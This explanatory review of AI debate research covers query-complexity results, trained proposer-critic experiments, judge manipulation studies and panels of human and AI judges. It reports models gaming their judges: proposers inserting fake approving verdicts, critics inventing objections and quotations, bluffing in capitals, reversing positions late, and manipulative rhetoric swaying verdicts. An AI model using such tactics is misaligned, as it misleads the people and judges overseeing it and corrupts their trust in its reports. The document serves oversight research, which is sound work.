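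The honest proposer needs only one robust argument, and training would reward it for finding one. For example, mathematicians can often prove that a number is prime without searching for factors, and such a proof may be short enough to write out in full.

Chen and colleagues suggest making a task more robust by asking several people the same question and accepting the majority answer. This protects against careless answers, but if an argument has 100 necessary steps and three people judge each one, two wrong answers out of 300 can still overturn the conclusion if they fall on the same step. Robustness requires separate lines of evidence, any of which could fail without overturning the conclusion. Chen and colleagues also cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no method with a single AI system and black-box judgements works for every computation, because some results depend on every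 answer.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) suggest that debaters could prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. They describe the hope that all relevant questions fall into one of these groups as optimistic. A long legal argument might fit neither, since each step could be both necessary and a matter of judgement.

One defence of the rule against fragile arguments is that human judgements are imprecise, so people should be suspicious anyway of a conclusion that depends on 100 of them all being right. If each judgement has a 99% chance of being right and the errors are independent, all 100 are right only 37% of the time. This is a good reason not to rely on the argument, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is false. A proposer that loses because of sensitivity has only failed to give a robust argument, and the opposite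 answer may have no robust argument either, so developers should treat the question as undecided.

### How little a judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies how much of a debate the judge needs to see. It defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (0s or 1s) that the judge must read, whether from the question or the debate, to reach the right verdict.

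Suppose the question is whether a file of a million bits contains an odd number of ones. After each bit, the proposer writes down whether the count so far is odd or even. If its final answer is wrong, at least one of these million entries does not follow from the entry before it and the corresponding bit of the file. The critic names such an entry, which takes 20 bits because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The judge reads those 20 bits, the disputed entry, the entry before it and the corresponding bit of the file, or 23 bits in total.

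The judge could not do much better. The value of each bit sends the judge to one of two places, so a judge who reads only 19 bits can reach at most about half a million places in the file. Some bits could then never affect the verdict, although flipping any one of them would change the right answer.

The same method works for more complicated questions. If the judge would normally have to do a long calculation to decide who won, the proposer writes out this calculation too, and the critic names one wrong step. For a calculation with a trillion steps, the judge would need to read only about 43 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every problem debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the length of the question.

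This result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and it is not known whether it holds for weaker ones. It therefore does not protect against obfuscated arguments, because the critic still has to find the wrong step. Bits are also a poor measure of human effort. A person can check whether a count is odd or even without training, but one step of a legal or scientific argument may fill a paragraph and take an expert an hour to assess.

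## Training models by debate under word limits

A proof that a good strategy exists does not guarantee that training will find it. Early attempts at training had more basic problems. The AI company Anthropic's models had often failed to engage with their opponents, so in 2023 it tried debates in which neither side saw the other's arguments. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported better results. Its debaters argued over questions about short stories, one for the right answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. Judges became more accurate as the debaters trained, but not when the models trained were consultants, which argue without an opponent.

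Those debaters had to defend assigned answers, so the experiment could not show whether a model learns through debate to choose the right answer itself. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in August 2026.

### The experiment

The proposer writes a solution to a competition mathematics problem, and the critic writes a critique of it. The judge decides whether the proposer's final answer is correct. Before writing, each debater can reason at any length, and neither the opponent nor the judge sees this reasoning.

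A single model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played both roles and learned from both. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged during training. The judge alone solved about 67% of the problems. The debating model started slightly below that but soon exceeded it.

Kenton and colleagues ran the judge eight times on each debate and set each debater's reward to its share of the votes. If six of the eight votes favoured the proposer, the proposer received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

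The study compared debate with two other forms of training. The single-player baseline had no critic, and the judge saw only the proposer's solution. In the other, a program rewarded the proposer for matching the known answer, which gives a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve.

After training, developers would keep only the proposer's first solution and discard the critic. Kenton and colleagues therefore compare the critic to a defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as the proposer learns to give correct solutions.

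### Peak accuracy and what happens after it

On problems held back from training, accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without a critic (the baseline) and 77.3% with verified answers (the upper limit). Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the upper limit. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak than the baseline, but warn that this figure is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison also uses only four debate runs, three baseline runs and one run with verified answers.

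A difference of two percentage points would be a modest benefit. The larger difference appeared after the peak, when the baseline proposer's accuracy fell even as its reward kept rising. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. Developers can stop a baseline run at its peak only if they can measure accuracy, which requires knowing the correct answers, and if they knew those, they would not need a judge.

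Accuracy fell because the judge became less reliable. Suppose a proposer solves 75 of 100 problems. At first, the judge accepts 70 of the 75 correct answers and 5 of the 25 wrong ones. Later, the proposer still solves 75 problems but has learned to sound more convincing, and the judge accepts 74 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, raising the number of accepted answers from 75 to 94.

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one that guesses:

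MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

*TP* is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, *TN* the number of wrong answers it rejects, *FP* the number of wrong answers it accepts, and *FN* the number of correct answers it rejects. In the example, the coefficient falls from 0.73 to 0.34. The proposer also has less incentive to be right. The chance of acceptance rises from 93% to 99% for a correct answer and from 20% to 80% for a wrong one, so the proposer gains much less by solving the problem.

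In the baseline, the coefficient fell steadily. The proposer learned to write comments that approved its own solution as if they came from the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did at 60%. The judge's written assessments meanwhile shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

One of these solutions concerned a secretary who always types the letter on top of a pile. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, the eighth has been typed by lunchtime, and the problem is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The proposer assumed that the ninth letter would always be typed first after lunch, and answered 128, the number of possible sets of letters remaining from the first seven. It then added several made-up verdicts in its own favour, and the judge accepted the answer. But the secretary may have typed the ninth letter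 before lunch, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon, so there are *k* + 2 possible orders if *k* of the first seven letters remain. Adding these up over every possible set of remaining letters gives the correct answer, 704.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes the same problem in systems that train a model on its own verdicts without reference answers. A critic gives the judge a reason to recheck a claim it would otherwise accept.

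### How word limits kept the game balanced

Adding a critic was not enough to keep the proposer accurate. In Kenton and colleagues' early runs, which had no word limit, critics won by writing more, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. This was probably because the proposer lost whether or not its answer was correct, so it had no incentive to answer correctly.

The critic has an advantage even without a higher word limit, because it sees the solution before it writes and can adapt its attack, while the proposer has to write a solution that will withstand any attack.

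The remedy was a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words on each critique. The critic's instructions stated the limit, and every word above it lowered the critic's reward. If, for example, each extra word lowered the reward by 0.01, twenty extra words would lower it by 0.2, while winning one more of the eight votes would raise it by only 0.125. The limit did not apply to the critic's private reasoning or to the proposer's solution.

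Unlike the Nyāya rule against excess, a word limit works even if the judge would have preferred a longer critique, because a program can count the words.

A short critique can be enough when the error is in one place. In one problem, the proposer had to find the smallest possible value of an expression and answered about 15.86. The critic, limited to 100 words, pointed out that the proposer had assumed a certain sum could be as small as about 3.62, when no permitted numbers produce that value. The judge checked this and rejected the solution. The true minimum is about 15.97, so the answer was wrong by less than 1%, and a judge without a critic might well have missed the error.

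Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the word limit can stop a critic from describing a subtle error clearly, even when a fuller explanation would help the judge.

The word limit did not make critics honest or calm. When allowed 150 words, they used more bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game, although the proposer's accuracy remained stable. Kenton and colleagues tested no limit above 150 words, so it is unclear how much longer critiques could get without upsetting the balance between critic and proposer.

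### Instructions to be honest

By default, the critic was instructed to act as an "Honest Broker", confirming correct solutions and mentioning only errors that changed the final answer. Its instructions included the sentence "Your primary duty is to the truth, not to winning at any cost."

The reward was the same as for any other critic. A critic earns nothing if it confirms a correct solution and all eight votes go to the proposer, but it earns 0.125 if it invents an objection that wins one vote. Early in training, critics often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end they rarely did. Other critics were told to present the strongest evidence against the solution, and both groups learned the same behaviour. They pointed out steps the proposer really had skipped, but they also complained about trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

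The judge could still reject many false objections. In one debate, the proposer correctly solved a problem about a geometric sequence, and the critic accused it of contradicting itself over the case where the first term is zero. The judge worked through that case and found no contradiction.

The reward also overrode instructions to deceive. Kenton and colleagues told some proposers to give convincing wrong answers. At first they did, though one revealed the instruction by writing, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later they ignored the instruction and solved the problems, and their peak accuracy was about the same as other proposers'. Solving a problem was probably an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. This is a mild test, because a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be harder to change than one that was only instructed to.

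An honest critic would also have had difficulty persuading the judge. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whether or not this favoured the proposer, but the critic improved only slowly. When they rewarded it only for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do this well, so it could tell the difference. They suggest that the judge may have been too resistant to changing its verdict or too inconsistent to provide a clear training signal.

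### Bluffing and rebuttals

To test a weaker judge, Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its answers to fewer than 50 words. The judge could no longer solve most problems by itself, so it had to rely on the debaters.

Its critics mostly bluffed by inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem, often in bold or capital letters. The judge often believed them. Some of these critics had instructions to mislead the judge, and training did not correct them because their lies worked.

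The weakened judge stayed most reliable in debates where the proposer could reply to the critique, followed by debates without this rebuttal and then the single-player baseline. Accuracy followed the same order. Accuracy with the weakened judge and a rebuttal was almost the same as with the normal judge and no rebuttal.

The style of debate did not improve. Proposers also used capitals and made accusations against the critic in their rebuttals. But the judge focused more on the mathematics, perhaps because it now had two conflicting accounts to compare.

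With the normal judge, a rebuttal made no difference. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports a similar result for untrained models, where most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. The paper notes that a rebuttal may still be useful in training, because a critic that expects a reply has a reason to avoid claims that the proposer can easily disprove.

Some bluffs contain no claim to disprove. In one debate before the weakened judge, the proposer had given a correct solution, and the critic asked the judge to examine one derivative carefully. The proposer replied that the derivative was standard, and the judge decided in the proposer's favour. The Nyāya rule against alleging a fault where there is none would probably not cover the critic's request, because it did not allege a fault.

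### Draws, numbered steps and other changes that did not help

Preliminary experiments that allowed draws did no better than the single-player baseline and sometimes did worse. Kenton and colleagues give no reason, but perhaps a draw gives right and wrong answers the same reward. A draw may still be the right outcome when developers use a debate to check a single answer, since they can then look for other evidence.

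Debates against a critic that did not learn were no better. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train together with the proposer.

They also tried two changes to the single-player baseline. In the first, the judge compared two solutions and chose the better one. The proposer learned to exploit the judge even faster, because the judge's preference often depended on something other than correctness.

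The second change required the proposer to write its solution in short numbered steps, so that the judge could check one at a time. Accuracy peaked at a lower level and then fell quickly. Kenton and colleagues speculate that the format left the model with less capacity for the mathematics. Nyāya debaters also had to present each argument in a fixed series of steps. The result suggests that such a rule may do more harm than good when the proposer is an AI system, but a single experiment on one type of problem cannot settle this.

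### Critics that exploit the judge while accuracy rises

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a different family of models and easier mathematics problems. The critic exploited the judge, but the proposer still improved. Kenton and colleagues point out that the starting model could already solve most of these problems, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, or about 600 words.

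Although the proposer's accuracy rose, the critics learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In four-turn debates, the critic sometimes began by agreeing that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer answer.

This is possible because training depends on how the rewards of different solutions compare. If the judge accepts only 20% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, the proposer's average reward is still four times as high for a correct answer as for a wrong one. In the runs by Kenton and colleagues without a word limit, the critic's dominance may have removed even this difference.

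A judge that accepts wrong answers teaches the proposer to give them, so if a developer needs only a good proposer, a judge that is too harsh may do less damage than one that is too generous. However, nobody could use the harsh judge's verdicts to decide whether a particular answer is right.

The late reversal would also have been a fault under the Nyāya rules, where a debater could lose for abandoning an earlier position. Here the change is visible in the transcript, so even a weak judge could penalise a critic that accepts a solution and later rejects it without a new reason. A critic that never accepts the solution would escape this penalty.

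### Does the critic need training?

Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment studied the question in 2026 without training any models. They generated 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, then selected the ones that did best with the judge. This requires about 52,500 texts per problem but lets researchers vary the pressure on each debater separately.

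The method is called best-of-*n*. It draws *n* solutions at random and keeps the one with the highest score. If there are *N* solutions and the solution of rank *r* has the *r*-th lowest score, the probability of selecting it is

(*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ

With 50 solutions and *n* = 10, the highest-scoring solution has an 18% chance of selection, compared with 2% in a random draw. Increasing *n* therefore simulates further training. For the critic, the method is more likely to select critiques that lead to a low score for the solution.

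On programming problems, stronger selection without a critic made the proposer win more often but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this effect. On programming problems and visual puzzles, debate did better than giving the proposer more text for reasoning, so the benefit did not come from length alone. On formal mathematical proofs, the third type of problem, extra reasoning was more useful than debate, and adding a rebuttal reduced accuracy.

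Selecting better critiques brought no measurable benefit over using the critic's ordinary ones. This seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' finding that the critic has to learn. The results may differ because best-of-*n* selects separately for each problem, while training lets a proposer find one trick and use it on every problem. Kenton and colleagues found evidence that such tricks carry over easily to new problems. When they trained on only a fifth of the problems, what the model learned from verified answers carried over much less well, but what it learned about convincing the judge carried over almost as well as before. A fixed critic might therefore be sufficient for a while but fail once the proposer has learned what the critic overlooks.

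Arcadia Alignment also warns that its main results cover only 28 problems and that small effects of a better critic could have gone unnoticed. Its debaters could not reason privately, which sometimes harmed honest critics. A critic would name several supposed errors, withdraw them one by one and then find a real one after the judge had stopped trusting it.

The critic's ability relative to the judge's also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compared five pairings of untrained models on code and logic tasks. Debate improved on consultancy in the three pairings where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, but the judge took the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself and did far less checking once it had read a critique.

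### An attempt to train prover-estimator debaters

Kenton and colleagues used a simple debate with one critique and at most one reply. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models on prover-estimator debate, in which the critic gives probabilities for sub-claims instead of locating an error.

The experiments used questions about long stories and small versions of Meta's Llama model, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Larger AI models judged the final sub-claims. Learning failed at every size. The table shows what happened to the theory's assumptions.

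| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| The critic gives accurate probabilities | Its errors fluctuated without lasting improvement, and its estimates often stayed near 50%. |
| The proposer divides a claim into relevant sub-claims | Sub-claims drifted away from the original claim. |
| Each debater adapts to the other | The proposer's behaviour hardly changed, and its average reward stayed near zero or below. |
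| The final judgement is reliable | The judgements were inconsistent and only weakly related to correctness. |

These failures made each other worse. If a sub-claim has little to do with the story, the judge cannot assess it consistently. The critic then gets poor feedback, and the proposer cannot learn where the critic's estimates are wrong.

Guan and Hou call the problem structural and suggest that the theory's incentives do not translate into something a model can learn. Their evidence is too weak to establish this, because the proposer barely changed during training, so it is still unclear what a capable proposer would do under these incentives. They also list the small models, short debates and limited computing power among the likely causes, and they do not consider the result a refutation of the protocol.

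The experiment also departed from the theory, in which the critic gains whatever the proposer loses. Guan and Hou instead trained the critic on the larger models' verdicts about each sub-claim, using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the estimate and the truth. An estimate of 50% always receives a penalty of 0.25, while a confident mistake can receive almost 1, so a critic that cannot understand the story does best to stay near 50%. They did not test obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol was designed to address.

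### When a rule changes a trained debater's behaviour

The experiments suggest a simple condition for when a rule will bind a trained debater. This is an inference from their results. Suppose that breaking a rule gains a debater *g* in reward, that somebody detects the breach with probability *p*, and that a detected breach costs *c*. Training discourages the breach only if

*p* × *c* > *g*

A program detects every breach of a word limit, so the probability of detection, *p*, is 1, and the penalty only has to exceed the gain from the extra words to deter a breach. The instruction to be an honest broker had no penalty of its own, so the penalty, *c*, was zero unless the judge happened to see through a false objection. *p* was also low when the judge was weakened, and bluffing became common.

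A rule against invented quotations would be easy to add, because a program can check whether the quoted words appear in the solution. If an invented quotation gains one vote in eight, or 0.125 points, and the penalty for detection is a full point, the program must catch more than one in eight to deter them. It could catch nearly all of them, but it would miss accurate quotations that misrepresent the solution.

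People can respond to rules more strongly than this condition predicts. In Boudreau and McCubbins's experiment, a 50% risk of a $1 fine made experts much more honest, although lying could still be profitable on average. Some of them may have disliked being caught, or treated the fine as a sign that lying was wrong. The historical rules could draw on similar feelings, such as the concern Aristotle's debaters had for their reputation. Training gives an AI debater no such reason to be honest unless developers build one into the reward.

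Penalizing critics for every specific false accusation may also teach them to make vague ones instead, like the request to examine the derivative. Developers could require each critique to name a step and say what is wrong with it, but this would prevent a critic from raising an honest suspicion that an argument is obfuscated when it cannot find the error.

Penalties for false accusations can also discourage true ones, because judges make mistakes. If critics lose a point whenever the judge considers an accusation false, and the judge wrongly dismisses 30% of true accusations, an honest critic loses an average of 0.3 points per true accusation. If a true accusation usually wins only two extra votes, worth 0.25 points, the critic scores better by not reporting a real error.

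## How judges are misled, and whether panels help

Rewards and penalties in AI debate depend on the judge's verdict, so a judge's mistakes can make a good rule ineffective. Since 2022, researchers have measured how often debates lead people and weaker AI models to the right answer, and what misleads them. They have also begun to test whether several judges do better than one.

### Debates over a hidden text

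In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about long stories. In 2023, Michael and colleagues tested longer debates about stories that only the debaters could read, and found that judges were ten percentage points more accurate than in consultancies.

Twelve of the 19 participants came from New York University's debate team. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each of the two answers, then ended the debate or asked for another round. The judge's score was

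log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

Here *p* is the final probability given to the correct answer, and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. If another round raises *p* from 80% to 85%, the score gains about 0.09, and the rule deducts 0.05 for the extra round. Going from 95% to 97% adds only 0.03, so the judge should stop. This scoring rule saves time, but it also encourages a judge who is wrongly confident to stop too early.

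In 25% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped after a single round. In another 8%, the judge stopped immediately after switching sides, so neither debater could answer the new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring an extra round in both situations. The judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater in 38% of the wrong verdicts, and the honest debater failed to use important evidence in 46%. These percentages describe only about two dozen debates, and some errors had several causes.

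Judges were also overconfident. When they gave an answer at least a 95% probability, they were right 88% of the time.

Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge in 40% of cases. GPT-4, the AI consultant, was such a poor liar that judges were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues therefore expect debate to begin to outperform consultancy as AI systems get better at both deceiving and arguing.

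Nobody had told the judges to punish lies heavily, but they usually ruled against a debater caught in an obvious one, so an exposed lie in effect became a ground of defeat. Like the Indian rules, this one could go wrong, and some dishonest debaters persuaded the judge that their honest opponent had lied.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) repeated the hidden-text design with AI debaters. Debate made weaker judges more accurate, and selecting more persuasive speeches improved their accuracy further. People were better judges than AI models in every format.

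In all these experiments, the debaters could supply facts that the judge had no other way to learn. Holland and colleagues point out that even when the judge reaches the correct verdict, a debater can still choose which true statements to present.

### When the judge can see everything

Debate has a smaller advantage when the judge can also read the text, which suggests that part of the benefit came from finding evidence rather than testing arguments. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* found that when no information was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone. Debate could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or the same model as them.

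*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) examines when debate does help. The judges saw the task and the proposer's answer, and had to say whether the answer was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning.

They scored judges with macro-F1 because plain accuracy can overrate a judge who accepts every answer. If 70 of 100 answers are correct, a judge who accepts all 100 has an accuracy of 70%. The F1 score for each type of answer, correct or wrong, is 2*h*/(2*h* + *e*), where *h* is the number of answers of that type the judge identified and *e* is the judge's total number of errors. Here it is 140/170, or 0.82, for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.41.

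The table shows by how many percentage points debate raised macro-F1 compared with consultancy, and how often judges who reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, in consultancy | Judge checked, in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
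| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairings, as noted earlier, the critic outclassed the judge and the judge checked its criticisms. In the other two, neither condition held, so it is unclear from these five pairings which condition matters more. The size of the gain also depends on how the judge's instructions are worded. With simpler instructions, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points.

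Where debate helped, it mainly reduced how often judges accepted wrong answers, by 7 to 10 points. Judges rejected correct answers about as often as before. Adding a second consultant did not produce the same benefit on the programming problems, so the benefit probably did not come from the extra text.

Before anyone relies on debate, Elasky and colleagues recommend testing whether the critic recognises errors better than the judge does, and whether the judge checks what the critic says. Developers can run this test on questions with known answers, but they would have to assume that the result carries over to other questions.

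### Four ways to sway a verdict

A judge who checks arguments may still respond to how a debater presents them. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect at Brown University and reported it in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*.

The experiment used four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each debater gave three speeches, first presenting facts, then arguing, then rebutting. Each story had one plain debate and 16 versions in which one side used a manipulative style, for 68 debates in total. The manipulative debater accused the real culprit in half of those versions and the innocent suspect in the other half.

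Each of 369 people read one debate and named a culprit, earning a 50-cent bonus if correct. On average, manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). If two debaters were otherwise evenly matched, one who manipulated would win about 59% of the time.

| Manipulation | What the debater did | Shift in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
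| Anchoring | Placed information so that it would frame what followed | 9.2 (−2.4 to 20.4) |
| Fallacies | Used faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 (−3.9 to 18.0) |
| Jargon | Used technical or legal-sounding language that added no substance | 7.2 (−3.9 to 17.8) |
| Verbosity | Spoke at greater length and gave one more supporting reason | 11.1 (−0.8 to 22.3) |

The study establishes an overall effect, but every interval in the table includes zero, so it does not establish the effect of any single manipulation. The result for verbosity is also hard to interpret, because it may be fair to change one's mind when given an additional reason.

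Liu and colleagues selected manipulative speeches for their effect on AI judges. Six AI models judged each debate first, and the team rewrote it unless at least one model moved towards the manipulating side and none moved away. Ordinary jargon or padding might therefore have less effect than the study found. But training AI debaters also selects for whatever works on a judge, and it can search through far more speeches than this study did.

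The opponent's speeches were the same as in the plain debate, so the opponent never pointed out a fallacy or asked what a piece of jargon meant. Exposing such tricks is supposed to be the main benefit of having an opponent. The study shows that people can be manipulated when nobody objects. An opponent that replied to the actual speech might have reduced the effect.

When asked after the verdict, 30% of participants correctly identified the manipulating side, and 48% of them had voted for it, compared with 63% of the others. Noticing a trick may protect a judge, but having voted against a side may also have made people readier to call it biased.

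Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The first speaker therefore won about 60% of the time, whether or not it was the true side. However, the accuser of a given suspect always spoke in the same position, so with only four stories, the more convincing case may have come first by chance.

If the two groups were about equal in size, as the design intended, overall accuracy was only about 52%. Accusing the real culprit instead of the innocent suspect then raised a debater's share of verdicts from about 48% to 52%. That four-point gain is smaller than what a debater could gain by manipulating, so training on such verdicts would reward style more than truth.

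Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist that requires them to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before deciding. This might help, because among participants who explained their verdict, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. But nobody has yet tested whether telling judges to look for such evidence would make them more accurate.

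### Correcting mistaken beliefs

Carro, Mester and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026. They asked people about scientific and technological developments that few participants knew well, and recorded their answers before and after a debate.

One question was about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true answer was that the government banned such flights, and the false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then gave up. Someone who thinks that nobody has ever built a supersonic aircraft will tend to choose the false answer. The team selected participants so that about half began with a mistaken general belief of this kind. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the answers, in three turns of at most 100 words.

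Accuracy in the debate group rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while people who instead questioned a single AI consultant did not improve. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its rise could be regression to the mean. Another group, which read a debate before discussing it, started at 52% and rose to 63%. That increase was not significant after correction for multiple tests, but it makes chance a less likely explanation for the first group's rise.

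In a further test, people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time. This suggests debate may correct the underlying belief, but the result could also be due to chance.

These findings are compatible with the Brown study because the two teams measured different things. Carro and colleagues compared judges before and after a debate in which neither side was told to use manipulative rhetoric. Liu and colleagues compared debates with and without such rhetoric and did not ask judges for their views beforehand. Suppose that 41 of 100 judges are right at first and 58 are right after an ordinary debate. If manipulation by the false side lowered accuracy by 8.6 percentage points, about 49 would be right, so the debate would still have helped, but only about half as much. If manipulation by the true side raised accuracy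 by the same amount, about 67 would be right. These figures illustrate how both results can hold, but they are not predictions, because the studies used different questions.

AI models gave mixed results as judges. They already knew many of the facts, so most began with high accuracy:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
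| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it gives a judge new information, as in the hidden-text experiments. A model that would answer correctly without the debate has little to gain from it, and a clever argument for the false answer can lead it to switch to that answer.

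The researchers also instructed some models to hold a mistaken general belief. Debate raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy only when its assigned belief was correct. When the belief was wrong, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. Each model had to answer from its assigned perspective but also change its mind if it heard strong reasons, so the results may partly reflect how a model handles conflicting instructions.

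### Panels of people

Several judges might cancel out one another's mistakes. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a list of research priorities, asks whether developers should combine several people's verdicts, give confident judges more weight, or let judges talk before they decide. Carro and colleagues provide early answers to all three.

To test voting, the researchers grouped people's individual verdicts into panels after the experiment. Panels deciding by simple majority were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by each judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest figure for any human format in the study.

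Most of that improvement came from the debate itself. Individual judges in the same experiments were right 61.3% of the time after reading a debate, so voting added one to four percentage points. By Condorcet's theorem, a majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 67% of the time. The evidence for weighting votes by confidence is also weak, since the percentages fit 45 correct panels out of 72 with a simple majority and 47 with weighted votes.

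A judge's confidence gives some indication of whether the verdict is right. Carro and colleagues found that 75% of verdicts were right when judges' confidence was at least 85 out of 100, but only 28% of verdicts met that threshold. A developer could use such a threshold to choose which debates to train on. But this would reward debaters for making judges feel certain, and the judges in the hidden-text debates were already overconfident.

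Discussing the debate made no measurable difference to accuracy. Groups of two to four people discussed it for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. This gives some support to Hedden's proposal that jurors should vote without free discussion, although the discussion did no clear harm. In another test, each person discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not significant.

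### Panels of AI models

Carro and colleagues also built panels from copies of Claude Sonnet 4. In panels of three, they gave two copies one general belief and the third the opposite. Half the panels started with a correct majority and half with a mistaken one, so panels that simply followed their majority would be right about half the time.

Voting did little better, with panels reaching 53.8% accuracy by simple majority and 55.3% by weighted vote. Neither result was significantly better than the panels' accuracy before the debate. Requiring the panel to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. The drop came from panels that had started with a correct majority, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

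The copies tended to switch to the majority view. When the panel had to reach consensus, a judge in the minority changed its answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for a judge in the majority. Without that requirement, the figures were 25.1% and 8.2%.

In panels of three without a consensus requirement, copies that held a correct minority view abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while copies that held a mistaken minority view switched to the right answer 17.7% of the time. The correct minority had even been more confident beforehand. False positions were at least as persuasive to these judges as true ones, which is troubling for a method that relies on lies being harder to defend.

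Mixed panels did better than panels of identical models. Carro and colleagues drew seven judges from five models and gave them varied personal backgrounds. Discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels of seven identical models fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In mixed panels, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer only 11.1% of the time, while those in a mistaken minority switched to the right answer 27.8% of the time.

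It is unclear whether the different models or the different backgrounds produced this benefit, because the researchers varied both at once. They also did not test mixed panels that voted without discussion, so discussion might be unnecessary in such panels. Panels of seven identical judges were no more accurate than panels of three.

### Errors that judges share

A trained debater will look for mistakes that a panel's judges share. In a 2026 paper on judge hacking, Voudouris, Witte and Akata show that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce the risk. Suppose a certain phrase makes one model accept any answer. The phrase would win all three votes on a panel of three copies of that model, but might win only one on a panel of three different models. For a majority, the debater would then need a trick that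 works on at least two of them, which it could still learn in training if one exists.

The panel experiments do not test this, because the debaters defended assigned answers and did not learn from the verdicts. A panel can be accurate on ordinary debates and still fail on the claims a debater would steer it towards.

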